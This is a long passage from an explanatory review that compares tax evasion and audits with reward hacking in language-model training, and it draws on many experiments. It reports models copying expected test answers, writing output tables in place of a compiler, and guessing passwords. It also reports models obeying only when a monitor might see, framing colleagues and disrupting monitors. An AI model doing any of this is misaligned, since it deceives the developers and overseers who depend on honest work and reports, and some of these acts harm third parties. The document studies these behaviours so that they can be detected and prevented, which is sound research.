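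Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on arithmetic puzzles with a 3-billion-parameter model, using one run of random checks. Late hacking was 50% when the checks covered random groups and 0.08% when they covered the groups with the fewest passes. Here the targeted checks also raised the share of new problems the model solved by 5.3 percentage points.

### Why groups with few passes matter most

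In GRPO, how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from an answer depends on its score relative to the rest of its group. Researchers call this relative score the advantage. Consider a group of 16 answers in which four are hacks and the other twelve are ordinary failures:

| Score given to each hack | Push on each hack | Push on each failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 (not checked) | +1.68 | −0.56 |
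| 0.5 (scored as a failure) | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (penalised) | −1.68 | +0.56 |

In the first row, the average score is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 1.34, so each hack gets a push of (3.5 − 1.25)/1.34 = 1.68. Scoring the hacks as failures makes all 16 scores equal, so the model learns nothing from the group. With the penalty, every push keeps its size but changes direction.

The push towards an unchecked hack is stronger when fewer answers in its group pass. If k of the K answers in a group pass, it is

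√[(K − 1)(K − k)/(Kk)].

In a group of 16 answers, the normalized advantage is 3.75 for a single passing answer, 1.68 for each of four and 0.56 for each of twelve. A check that overturns a pass therefore reverses a stronger push toward that answer when few answers in the group passed.

Suppose a batch has three groups, with 2, 4 and 12 passes, and every pass is a hack. The budget allows six checks, enough to check a third of the 18 passes.

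| Hacks in the group | Total push on hacks, no checks | Total push on hacks, fewest passes first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | +5.1 | −5.1 |
| 4 | +6.7 | −6.7 |
| 12 | +6.7 | +6.7 |
| All three groups | +18.5 | −5.1 |

With six well-chosen checks, training pushes against hacking overall. If each group instead had a one in three chance of being checked, the total would average +6.2, and hacking would keep growing. Random checks would have to reach half of the groups to break even, because an uncaught hack gains as much as a caught one loses. The taxpayer with a penalty of twice the tax broke even at one half for the same reason.

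Real groups mix hacks with correct answers, so the break-even point varies. Checks on groups with few passes also tended to catch more hacks. In the first five steps, 55–63% of these targeted checks caught one, against 44–46% of checks on random groups. Li and colleagues calculated the total push on hacks at the start of each run, and its direction correctly predicted whether hacking would nearly disappear or persist in 33 of 39 runs. They had committed to 16 of those predictions beforehand, and 13 of the 16 were correct. The size of the push was a less reliable guide. A rule designed to make the push more negative left late hacking at 48%, compared with 31% for the simpler rule.

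### Failing a hack or penalising it

Targeting the checks did not help when a caught hack merely counted as a failure. In single runs, Li and colleagues checked the eight groups with the fewest passes at every step. Late hacking was 46% when caught hacks scored 0.5, compared with 42% when they checked eight random groups. When caught hacks scored −2.5, the same targeting rule reduced late hacking to 0.04%. Scoring a hack as a failure removes its reward, but training still reinforces the hacks in all the unchecked groups, and no penalty counteracts this.

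Without a penalty, even checking every passing answer didn't reliably stop hacking. The hacking rate late in training was 21%, 1.4% and 8.4% in three such runs, whereas the penalty eliminated hacking in all three. One likely reason is that some answers both solved the problem and attempted the trick, and still earned full marks, which reinforced the trick.

The penalty didn't have to be large, since one run with a score of −0.25 for a caught hack also succeeded. In the example group, −0.25 has the same effect as −2.5 because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference.

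That also limits what a heavy penalty can do. In the tax model, an authority that audits half as often can compensate by doubling the penalty rate. In GRPO with groups of 16, the push against a caught hack cannot exceed 3.75, however low its score. When Li and colleagues cut the budget for checks to a tenth of passing answers, targeted checks with the usual penalty left hacking late in training at 40% and 45% in two runs. Scoring caught hacks at −11.5 brought hacking down to 2% for a while, but it returned to 10% by the end of the run and reached 45% soon after training resumed. The usual penalty was enough when they checked a fifth of passing answers.

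Strengthening the correction after dividing by the standard deviation did work at a check rate of one tenth. Multiplying the change in each checked group's pushes by 3.1 reduced late hacking to 0.04%, although only in one run.

### Random checks can work, at a price

The same kind of scaling can make random checks effective. If a developer checks each group with a probability of one third, tripling the changes that result from a check makes the average update equal to the one that checking every group would produce. On the programming problems, this method nearly eliminated hacking in two runs and left it at 3.4% in the third.

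On the arithmetic puzzles it also reduced hacking to about 2% or less, but its models solved 8.0–11.5 percentage points fewer new problems than those trained with targeted checks. Checking every passing answer did not cause this loss, and its results were within about two points of those from targeted checking, which used only 28% as many checks. Li and colleagues therefore attribute the loss to the randomness of the scaled corrections and the way the method spread its checks, though they haven't worked out which part of the randomness is responsible.

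### Why 1% was enough in one experiment and a third wasn't in the other

Rentschler and Roberts' experiment differs from Li and colleagues' in ways that make checks much more powerful, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other.

One difference is how often the model could solve the problems without hacking. It could solve more than 90% of the grade-school problems, so a group of answers to a problem with a known solution would usually include correct ones for training to reinforce. On the programming problems, fewer than half of the answers were correct. If a group contains only hacks and honest failures, knowing the right answer doesn't help unless the developer scores hacks below honest failures.

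The studies also differed in when the checks began. Rentschler and Roberts supplied known answers from the start of training, before the model had learned to fool the evaluator. Li and colleagues began with a model that was already hacking in a quarter of its answers. It may take fewer checks to prevent hacking than to stop it after a model has learned it.

With the logarithmic reward in the mathematics experiment, a caught hack could also lose far more than an uncaught one gained, since training did not divide the reward by its standard deviation. For example, if the evaluator gives a correct solution a 97% probability and a persuasive wrong one 99%, the wrong solution earns only 0.02 more reward. If the evaluator then sees the known answer and lowers the wrong solution's probability to 1%, its reward falls by about 4.6. A 1% chance of losing 4.6 is an average loss of 0.046, more than the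 gain. These probabilities are hypothetical, but they show how the tax condition can hold even with very rare audits.

No experiment has changed these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. The starting amount of hacking can't be the whole explanation, because Moya and colleagues' random audits succeeded with a model first trained on equal numbers of hacks and correct answers. But when Li and colleagues adapted the method to the arithmetic puzzles, hacking late in training rose to 65% in a single run. This is weak evidence against the original method, which they had to alter because it made the model collapse within one step.

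Targeting checks by the number of passes may become less effective as hacking spreads. In the runs without a penalty, the share of hacks in groups where at least 12 of the 16 answers passed rose from about half to more than 80%. The groups with the fewest passes then contained no more hacks than random groups did.

### What random tax audits miss

Tax authorities face the same choice between random and targeted audits, and they use both. Most audits target returns that look risky. A smaller number are random, which lets the authority estimate total evasion and learn what risky returns look like.

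Random audits sample taxpayers fairly, but they reveal only the kinds of evasion that auditors can find. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) studied random audits of about 105,000 American taxpayers for the years 2006 to 2013. Auditors found that people at most income levels had failed to report 4–5% of their income, compared with only 0.6% for the top 0.01%.

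The targeted audits show that the random audits underestimated how much tax the top 0.01% left unpaid. The targeted audits covered about 17% of this group each year, and auditors recommended an average of $967 million in extra tax. Even if everyone else in the group had paid in full, that would be 1.2% of the tax the group owed, compared with the less than 0.05% implied by the random audits.

Guyton and colleagues found two large gaps in the random audits. Auditors had noticed a reporting problem for fewer than five of the 187 people who had a random audit before they disclosed a foreign account. Auditors also rarely examined the private businesses that provided up to half of the highest earners' income. Separate random audits of one common type of private business showed that these businesses under-reported their net income by about 20%.

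To explain why evasion by the highest earners is harder to find, Guyton and colleagues extend Allingham and Sandmo's model to let taxpayers pay a fixed cost to reduce their chance of detection. Suppose an offshore arrangement costs $50,000 and cuts that chance from 17% to 2%. With a penalty rate of 60%, it saves an average of 9 cents in penalties for each dollar hidden, so it is worth buying only if someone hides more than about $556,000.

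They stress that the audit procedures of the time caused these failures, not random selection. More audits of the same kind would have missed the same accounts. Li and colleagues' experiments avoided this problem because their stronger check was reliable and practical to run on every answer. They warn that if a stronger check had blind spots, training would push the model towards them.

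## Where does the gaming go when it moves instead of stopping?

When an overseer blocks one way of gaming a score, a model may switch to another trick that the same grader accepts, exploit mistakes that all the graders make, or neglect qualities that no signal measures. AI experiments have found all three. But they don't show that the total amount of gaming stays the same, and in some of them it fell considerably.

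Taxpayers make similar moves. Ecuadorian companies offset extra revenue with extra costs, and Honduran firms reported revenue just below the minimum-tax threshold. AI developers could easily miss such a move. Suppose 20 of every 100 answers use one trick and another two use a second. The developer blocks the first trick and keeps training, after which no answers use it but 18 use the second. A detector built for the first trick would find no hacks, although the total has only fallen from 22 to 18.

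### The next trick that the grader accepts

Developers can partly predict which trick a model will find first from what Lyu and colleagues call its exposure: how often the starting model produces it, times how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Multiplying this by the number of answers per training step gives the number of times each step will reward the trick at first. One of their runs had 256 answers per step and two planted tricks:

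| | Trick A | Trick B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the starting model's answers | 2.46% | 0.66% |
| How often the judge accepts it | 69% | 86% |
| Rewarded uses per step at the start | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| Step at which it took hold | 40 | 50 |

The judge accepted B more readily, but A took hold first because the model produced it almost four times as often. Neither factor alone predicts well which trick comes first. In the 12 main runs with hacking, the trick with the highest exposure always came first. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs, and the trick that the model produced most often came first in only two.

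Exposure also roughly predicts when hacking will start. In the main runs, a trick took hold after training had rewarded it about 230 to 800 times, and doubling its exposure roughly halved the time this took.

To simulate a patch, the researchers repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one trick. Hacking still occurred in all four. Exposure correctly predicted the first trick to take hold in three of them, while the trick that the judge accepted most often was never the first. In the two runs where the rule blocked the trick that had originally come first, another trick took hold just 10 and 20 steps later than the original had.

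In the prediction that failed, the judge accepted the predicted trick 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% acceptance rate for the starting model's answers overall. The trick therefore scored only slightly above its group's average, so training would have reinforced it only weakly.

The same comparison explains how one trick can replace another without anyone blocking it. At the start of the run in the table, the judge accepted about 22% of all answers, so both tricks did better than average, and A spread first because it was more common. Once A filled most of each group, the average approached A's acceptance rate of 69%, so A had little advantage, but B still beat the average. By step 300, B had replaced A, and a monitor that detected only A would have recorded a fall in hacking. This kind of replacement happened in three of the four runs that paired a common trick with one the judge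 accepted more often. In the fourth, the model stopped producing the more often accepted trick before it could spread.

These results come from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and cover only 14 known kinds of trick, all planted. A larger model might find tricks that the researchers' detectors miss.

How often a model produces a trick can also change through honest learning. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a known weakness by adding a bonus to its ordinary score whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as self-praise or particular words. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight setups, starting between step 68 and step 478. It started sooner when the feature had tended to appear in good answers early in training. It took more than 450 steps to start exploiting self-praise,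 which was more common in bad answers. Six runs can only suggest a pattern, but a plausible explanation is that rewarding good answers also makes the features that tend to appear in them more common.

A model can keep finding new loopholes long after people start patching the old ones. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a model to find high-scoring strategies under simulated versions of real regulations, including rules on drug patents and credit cards. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the system wrote a new rule against it, and later strategies that broke the rule earned nothing. In five of the simulations, this process ran for 100 rounds, and the model kept finding loopholes throughout. Later strategies often obeyed the wording of the new rules but used the same mechanism, because many rules described what a loophole looked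 like rather than what made it profitable.

The highest scores mostly came early, and some later strategies scored poorly, so the patches may have made gaming less profitable without ending it. A language model simulated each strategy's effects, so some loopholes might not work in reality.

### Mistakes that every grader makes

Adding a second grader removes only the tricks that the new grader detects. Similar graders tend to make the same mistakes, which is partly why four evaluators failed to prevent a collapse in Rentschler and Roberts' experiment.

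The weak and strong graders that Mahmoud and colleagues tested also shared three kinds of mistake. The researchers used a frontier model to sort more than 53,000 undeserved credits, of which 36% were for partly met requirements, 35% for missing content and 29% for points that were only related to the requirement. These proportions barely changed during training. A developer who adds another grader of the same type should therefore expect some of these mistakes to remain.

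Some mistakes that judges share have no obvious feature to block, such as a suspicious phrase or format. In Wang's example, a model correctly works out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but adds these up to 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge in the experiment accepted this fluent but wrong solution. Another judge that looks mainly for plausible reasoning might accept it too, although Wang didn't test this. A grader that knows the right answer or redoes the sum would catch the mistake.

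### Qualities that nobody grades

Even a grader that makes no mistakes can enforce only what its checklist covers. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this problem separately from graders' mistakes.

The exploitation rate, calculated every 25 training steps, measures the grader's mistakes. It is the share of newly gained checklist credit, weighted by each item's importance, that all three frontier models reject. On medical questions, it reached 65% with the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, but never exceeded 21% with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. On science questions, it rose from 63% to 75% with the weak grader and ranged from 19% to 28% with the strong one. These figures are conservative because credit doesn't count as false if even one frontier model accepts it.

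For the checklist's omissions, they had the frontier models compare answers from before and after training, once with the checklist and once without it. In the medical run with the strong grader, the judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklist. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. They also rated the answers on a seven-point scale:

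| Quality, judged without the checklist | Change after training |
| --- | --- |
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The checklists help explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that the answer avoided something undesirable. During training, the share of items the model satisfied rose from 28% to 43% for the first kind and fell from 52% to 50% for the second. Its answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

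It is much easier to list what a good medical answer should mention than every way it could mislead. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, because the researchers didn't train a model on checklists that gave errors more weight. The judges without a checklist were also language models, and asking them to rate conciseness may have made them stricter about length.

In a comparison across all four runs, overall quality fell less with the strong grader than with the weak one. It fell by 0.95 points against 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 points against 1.65 in science. If the strong grader had merely moved the gaming from false credit to unlisted qualities, quality should have fallen about as much with both graders. Better grading therefore reduced the total harm, though it left the checklist's omissions in place.

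Measuring what the signals leave out is the obvious next step, but it had mixed results in experiments with software tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, such as writing a database or a compiler. The agents could see tests of individual features and keep revising their code until it passed. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed many of the hidden ones.

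In one database program, for example, the code for joining tables and the code for grouping results each worked on its own, but the grouping code couldn't find columns that a join had created. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this deliberate. The agent had built each part to pass its own test without building what the parts needed to share.

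The researchers then added visible tests that combined features. On the database task, the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates fell from 35 percentage points to 9. On the compiler task it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. The researchers suggest that extra tests help when an agent can do the work but has had no reason to, and can backfire when the work is too hard for it. The agents used these tests to revise their programs but were not trained on them, so extra tests could have a different effect during training.

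### How to tell whether gaming fell or moved

The most direct check is to keep at least one signal out of training. One of Zhao and colleagues' agents wrote a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of the right outputs for the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because it had access only to the visible test score.

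A reserved signal stays useful only if nobody optimises against it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites an AI agent's instructions to improve its score on tasks such as reviewing contracts. The system sets aside some cases at the start and reports only the overall pass rate on them, so the part that rewrites the instructions has no information about which cases failed. On the test set with 19 reserved cases, Wahi found some evidence of real improvement. Most of the other test sets had only four to eight, so a single case could change the result by 12 to 25 percentage points.

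The reserved signal also has to differ from the training signal in the right way. A stronger judge that uses the same rubric can reveal the training grader's mistakes but not the rubric's omissions. If the training score is rising, comparing the stronger judge's scores with and without the rubric helps to separate the two:

| Stronger judge with the rubric | Stronger judge without the rubric | Likely explanation |
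| --- | --- | --- |
| Rises | Rises | The answers are improving |
| Flat or falls | Flat or falls | The model is exploiting the grader's mistakes |
| Rises | Falls | The model is neglecting what the rubric omits |

The first row could also mean that the stronger judge misses the same gaming as the training grader, so some of the checks should rely on human reviewers or known answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no other judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns the rubric. In all four runs, it closely followed the frontier models' scores and peaked within 100 steps of them, whereas the weak grader's score kept rising. But it can't detect problems that the rubric doesn't cover. In the medical run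 with the strong grader, the likelihood rose until the end of training, yet judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

Tracking each part of a score separately can expose gaming that the total hides. Yuan and colleagues' model, for example, gained points for format and length while its correctness fell. Wahi saw a similar pattern in a system with separate scores for finding a problem in a contract and for explaining it. After the instructions changed to make the agent fill its explanations with words the judge rewarded, the pass rate for explanations rose from 23% to 80%, but the agent got no better at finding problems.

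Accuracy can also mislead, because a model can give more correct answers without learning to solve new problems. After 50 steps of training with one judge, the share of correct answers among random samples from Wang's small model had risen by 13 percentage points, but accuracy had risen by only 0.4 points when the model always chose its most likely next word. Training had mostly made the model more consistent in giving the answers it already tended to give. The same thing happened when the reward came from known answers, so this pattern isn't a sign of hacking, but a developer could mistake it for proof that a new signal had worked.

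A developer can also look for changes in the training log. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early answers with later ones, guesses what the model is exploiting and searches for the step where the exploitation began. The agent found the start of hacking in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Monitors that read the model's reasoning one step at a time missed three of the six, probably because a single answer can look fine until someone compares it with earlier ones. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

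These results don't contradict Moya and colleagues' proof that you can't tell from a single grader's log alone whether accepted answers are correct. The agent also has its own knowledge of what a good answer looks like, which is the outside information required by the proof.

Monitoring a model's reasoning can also fail because the model can exploit a shortcut while writing a plausible explanation that hides it. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) calls this implicit reward hacking. Training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to hide its hacks instead of stopping.

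### Which detectors catch hacks in code?

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting hacks by coding agents: holding back some of the tests, having language models judge each solution, and checking whether the agent had edited the test files. The researchers gave the agents 154 hard programming problems and held back about 30% of the tests for each, up to ten. The other tests were in the same folder as the problem, so an agent could copy the expected answers into its code or change the tests. The researchers also reviewed the flagged cases themselves.

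- Held-out tests added little to what the model judges found. Across three commercial agents, 14 solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were hacks and three were rough shortcuts that didn't solve the whole problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed every test, including the held-out ones.
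- Model judges did best. On the 145 problems with clear requirements, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no hack that the researchers knew of. It made more mistakes on the other nine, where the tests rejected some valid answers or contained errors.
- Checking for edited files mostly caught harmless behaviour. Google's Gemini sometimes deleted the testing script after solving the problem correctly, apparently out of a habit of tidying up. It also edited the script once, which the researchers counted as a hack even though the solution was correct.

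The evidence for model judges rests on only 12 confirmed cases, and the researchers didn't review all the solutions that no detector flagged. They also note that other studies had less success with model judges, particularly on larger software projects.

Researchers disagree about what to count as hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also doesn't treat failing hidden tests as proof of hacking, but it counts hacks only among solutions that pass the visible tests, on the grounds that a failed solution hasn't exploited anything. Gabor and colleagues found that some of Claude Code's attempts to copy in answers failed even the visible tests, so this method would have left them out. It can measure how often hacking earns a reward, but it underestimates how often models try to hack.

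Newer benchmarks avoid some of these judgement calls by setting traps. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) places a known opportunity to cheat in a task, so that a program can detect whether the model takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) extends the method from games to 89 realistic coding tasks. A trap detects only the hack it was designed for, so a model that avoids it may still be cheating in another way.

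Wahi's impossible test cases work more broadly. To pass one contract test, an agent had to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no agent analysing the contract honestly would do. Agents still scored 47 out of 47, and it turned out that they had been reading the expected answers from saved files. Without access to those files, their pass rate was 68%. An impossible case can expose any method of stealing the answers, including ones the developer hasn't thought of, but not an agent that games the judge in other ways.

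A falling hacking rate on a fixed benchmark can mean that the hacking has moved to other tasks. Gabor and colleagues found less hacking in Anthropic's newer reasoning models, but they couldn't rule out that it had moved to harder tasks, since models have less reason to cheat on problems they can solve. Zhao and colleagues' results make this a serious possibility, because the largest gap between visible and hidden test scores was 21 percentage points on tasks needing fewer than 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks needing more than 25,000.

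## How far does the tax evidence carry over to AI?

Tax evidence helps predict where gaming will move when an overseer adds a signal, but it is a poor guide to how much gaming will remain or how much harm it will do. A firm considers a known rule and pays for a scheme to get around it. Training reinforces whatever high-scoring behavior a model happens to produce, and gaming often takes the model no extra effort. Gaming learned on one task can also appear on others. Models now often reason about how a grader will judge them, which makes them more like firms planning around a rule.

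### Choosing a loophole or stumbling on one

A finance manager can read a new tax law and work out the best response before filing anything, so Hungarian firms could cluster at the 2% margin in the year the rule began. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reinforce a trick only after the model has produced it, however much reward the trick would earn. In this respect AI is easier to oversee than firms are, because an additional grader only has to catch the tricks that the model is likely to produce.

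But the same limit applies to honest work. A firm that stops inventing costs can always report its real ones, whereas a model that gives up a trick may not know how to do the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) studied this in small grid games with a visible score and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In one game, a boat earns points from arrows as it goes round a track. GPT-5-mini, which had no training on the game, ended up stepping back and forth between two squares to collect points from the same arrow.

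The researchers then trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible scores. Those scores rose, but the hidden scores didn't improve and sometimes fell. The models already had a fairly rewarding strategy and settled on it before they discovered the safe one. Prompts that encouraged exploration didn't solve the problem. A second signal could make the old strategy less rewarding, but it couldn't reinforce a safe strategy until the model happened to try one.

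### Models that reason about the grader

A model that can work out what will earn reward is more like the finance manager. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) found that this kind of reasoning became more common as OpenAI's o3 trained on difficult tasks, before any safety training. Late in that training, it appeared in 62.1% of attempts at an impossible coding task. In one attempt, the model's reasoning covered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround.

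In another test, the model was told not to use code for its calculations. It considered doing so anyway, but obeyed after reasoning that a monitor would see the code. A taxpayer who fears an audit reasons in much the same way. The mere possibility of a check can therefore deter a model, but the model may stop obeying when it thinks nobody is checking.

Newer models also reason about graders. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 reasoned about graders in most long coding tasks at the start of reinforcement learning, even when the instructions didn't mention one. The rate stayed fairly constant during training. Anthropic believes most of these cases involved no gaming.

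A model's written reasoning can understate how much it takes graders into account. For its system card on the earlier Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In coding tasks, almost none of the signs of grader awareness found this way appeared in the model's text. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to this awareness, the model earned less reward, which suggests the awareness had been helping it score. Suppression mostly changed how the model presented its work, such as how often it flagged small decisions as judgement calls. The tool can produce false descriptions, although a second method supported the overall pattern. The researchers also studied a somewhat different version of the model from the one released.

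Reasoning about a grader doesn't prove that a model will do what the grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this by changing what models believed:

1. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward a compact way of writing loops in code, while users prefer ordinary loops.
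2. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and subtracted the second copy's rate of compact loops from the first copy's.

If the first copy writes compact loops 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users instead would have a negative gap.

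The gap was larger in a late version of o3 than in an early version from the same training run, which again had no safety training. In a related test, the model had promised a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool. The late version's belief about what the grader rewarded had a much larger effect on whether it kept the promise than the early version's did. This resembles how Pakistani companies moved to a new profit margin when the tax rate changed. As models get better at adjusting to what they believe is rewarded, they may find the unchecked part of a task by reasoning, which would make the tax evidence a better guide to their behaviour.

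### What a trick costs

Firms that evade tax pay for false invoices, lose efficiency by dealing in cash and risk prosecution. For a model, however, tricking the judge can be easier than doing the task. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, some AI judges accepted the words "Thought process:" as a solution to a mathematics problem.

Suppose a firm wants to save $1,500 in tax, and a second signal forces it to buy two false documents at $1,000 each instead of one. The firm will give up because the documents cost more than the tax it would save. A model that can write two documents as easily as one doesn't have that reason to stop. Tax studies therefore probably overstate how much a second signal would deter a model just by making gaming more work.

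A model also usually loses little when an attempt to cheat fails, because the attempt scores no worse than an honest failure. In one large set of coding tasks, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 earned reward by cheating in about 0.06% of training episodes, for example by finding reference solutions or hidden tests outside the task's own materials. On tasks that it shared with other recent models, it attempted to cheat in roughly 20% of episodes. The two figures may cover different tasks, and some of the attempts may have been harmless. A firm that had to pay for each attempt would have much less reason than a model to keep trying. A developer can similarly discourage a model by penalising the hacks it catches, as Li and colleagues did.

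### How tricks spread, and how developers correct them

Tax schemes have to spread from firm to firm, often through accountants or invoice sellers. In Ecuador, only about 5% of firms used invoices from known ghost firms. But all copies of an AI model share the same parameters, so a trick that training has reinforced can appear wherever the model is used.

Anthropic saw a possible case while training Mythos 5.1 to operate computers. In a small fraction of tasks, the model faced a login screen but had no password, and training rewarded it for guessing common passwords. Anthropic then tested its models on tasks that hadn't shown this flaw. All the production Claude models tried to find or guess credentials every time, and Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious hacks in about 20% of cases.

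Anthropic concluded that the habit had spread from the flawed tasks. But the test didn't include a model that had never trained on such tasks, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour those tasks caused. Shared parameters also help the overseer, because a developer who finds a trick in one copy knows that the others may use it, while a tax authority has to investigate each firm.

Developers can also correct a model more directly than a tax authority can correct taxpayers. They can return to an earlier version and retrain it, or train one copy with an extra signal and one without to see what the signal does. After the login problem, Anthropic examined all its computer-use tasks and found that about half rewarded hacking or were vulnerable to it. It removed these from future training until it could improve them. Earlier checks had missed some of the hacks because they used older, less capable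 models to test the tasks.

Retraining helps only if the developer notices the problem. In a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given it no warning of such severe misalignment. Højmark and colleagues add that training against misconduct may teach a model only what the grader now rewards, without changing its tendency to seek the grader's approval.

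### When gaming leads to other misconduct

If a minimum tax halves the profit that firms hide, the government recovers roughly half of the lost revenue. But in AI, the reward hacking that remains could do more damage than its frequency suggests. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) reported that models that learned to hack coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests.

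In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with models that anyone can download. They used programming tasks with three deliberate loopholes. For some models, they described the loopholes in the instructions and asked the models not to use them. They first trained the others on about 70,000 invented documents describing the loopholes. After reinforcement learning, the researchers gave the models six tests of misconduct.

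All four models learned to hack in most of the settings tried when their instructions included descriptions, but only the two Olmo models did with the documents. The table shows how often the Olmo models misbehaved after learning from the documents, with two training runs for each.

| Model | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
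| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The highest average, from the first run, comes mostly from the framing test. Without that test, it would be 2.4%. The researchers also trained comparison models on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. The 32-billion-parameter model showed significantly more misconduct than its comparison model, but the difference was less clear for the smaller model. In two of the four models, the documents had already increased misconduct before any reinforcement learning. Hacking may therefore lead to other misconduct, but not reliably.

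OpenAI found no misconduct when it ran two of the original tests on o3 during training. However, o3 rarely succeeded at hacking during that period, so this is weak evidence about models that hack often.

Suppose a second grader cuts successful hacks from 20% of answers to 5%. The direct harm falls by about three quarters, but the wider misconduct might fall by less if a few rewarded hacks are enough to cause it. For most runs, Golechha and colleagues tested a version of the model saved just after hacking peaked, so their results don't show the effect of a lower rate. The hacks that get past a second grader may also involve more deception than the ones it catches.

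Developers can separately try to stop unwanted behaviour from spreading into wider misconduct. With inoculation prompting, the training instructions ask for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model learns it as a response to the request instead of as a general habit. In a 2025 post on the method, Anthropic cites work by Tan and colleagues in which inoculation prompting prevented wider misconduct, and work by Azarbal and colleagues in which it reduced reward hacking during reinforcement learning. But it is hard to predict which instructions will work, and longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

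### The objection to relying on graders

Some alignment researchers object that adding graders doesn't change what the model searches for. Suppose one accountant wants a correct tax return and another wants a return that passes every check. The second accountant looks for mistakes in the checks, whether there are two checks or ten. Extra checks make those mistakes more difficult to exploit, but if she is skilled enough and considers enough possible returns, she will find one that all the checks wrongly accept. The first accountant is much less likely to file such a return because she isn't looking for one.

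On this view, a developer who builds a model that aims for high grades has created an opponent for the graders. No grader is likely to withstand a far more capable opponent, and using several graders only postpones the failure. Developers should instead try to build a model that cares about the task itself.

This objection applies to models that aim for high grades. A model can learn from grades without aiming for them, just as a student can learn from marked homework without caring only about marks. The strength of the objection therefore depends on which kind of model training produces. Højmark and colleagues' results support it, because o3 increasingly followed the grader over its users and developers. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5 give it less support, because suppressing grader awareness mostly changed the model's style.

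The best reply is that developers have no perfect signal to use instead. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues note that qualities such as truthfulness are hard to define in a program. Any simple score will rate some very different answers the same, such as a valid proof and a convincing fabrication. Even a developer who wants a model to care about the task has to decide which behaviour to reward. If one grader would accept a fabrication but another rejects it, the model has less incentive to learn to fabricate.

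Layers of oversight may also stay effective for longer if some of them aren't used as rewards. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that an AI system is more likely to exploit a helper model if the system is trained on the helper's output or is aware of its own situation. During most of Mythos 5's later training, Anthropic monitored the model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty and reward hacking, but never used the monitor's scores as a reward. Anthropic did sometimes fix training problems that the monitor revealed, so the monitor influenced training indirectly.

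The reply is convincing as long as graders can catch most of a model's tricks. A developer who already trains against one flawed grader will usually do better to add another that rejects what the first misses, unless the added grader is needed for independent checks. But the reply gives no reason to think that several graders will catch most of the tricks of a model far more capable than they are.

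### Which findings match

Four of the main tax findings have at least a rough counterpart in AI experiments. Others have no clear counterpart, and some AI findings have no counterpart in the tax studies.

| Finding | Tax evidence | AI evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A second signal with a different weakness reduces gaming | Minimum taxes in Pakistan and Honduras | Reward models with different pretraining (Eisenstein and colleagues) |
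| Gaming moves to whatever the signals leave out | Revenue notices in Ecuador | Training on medical checklists (Mahmoud and colleagues) |
| Opposing interests expose cheating | VAT invoices in Chile | Debate training (Kenton and colleagues) |
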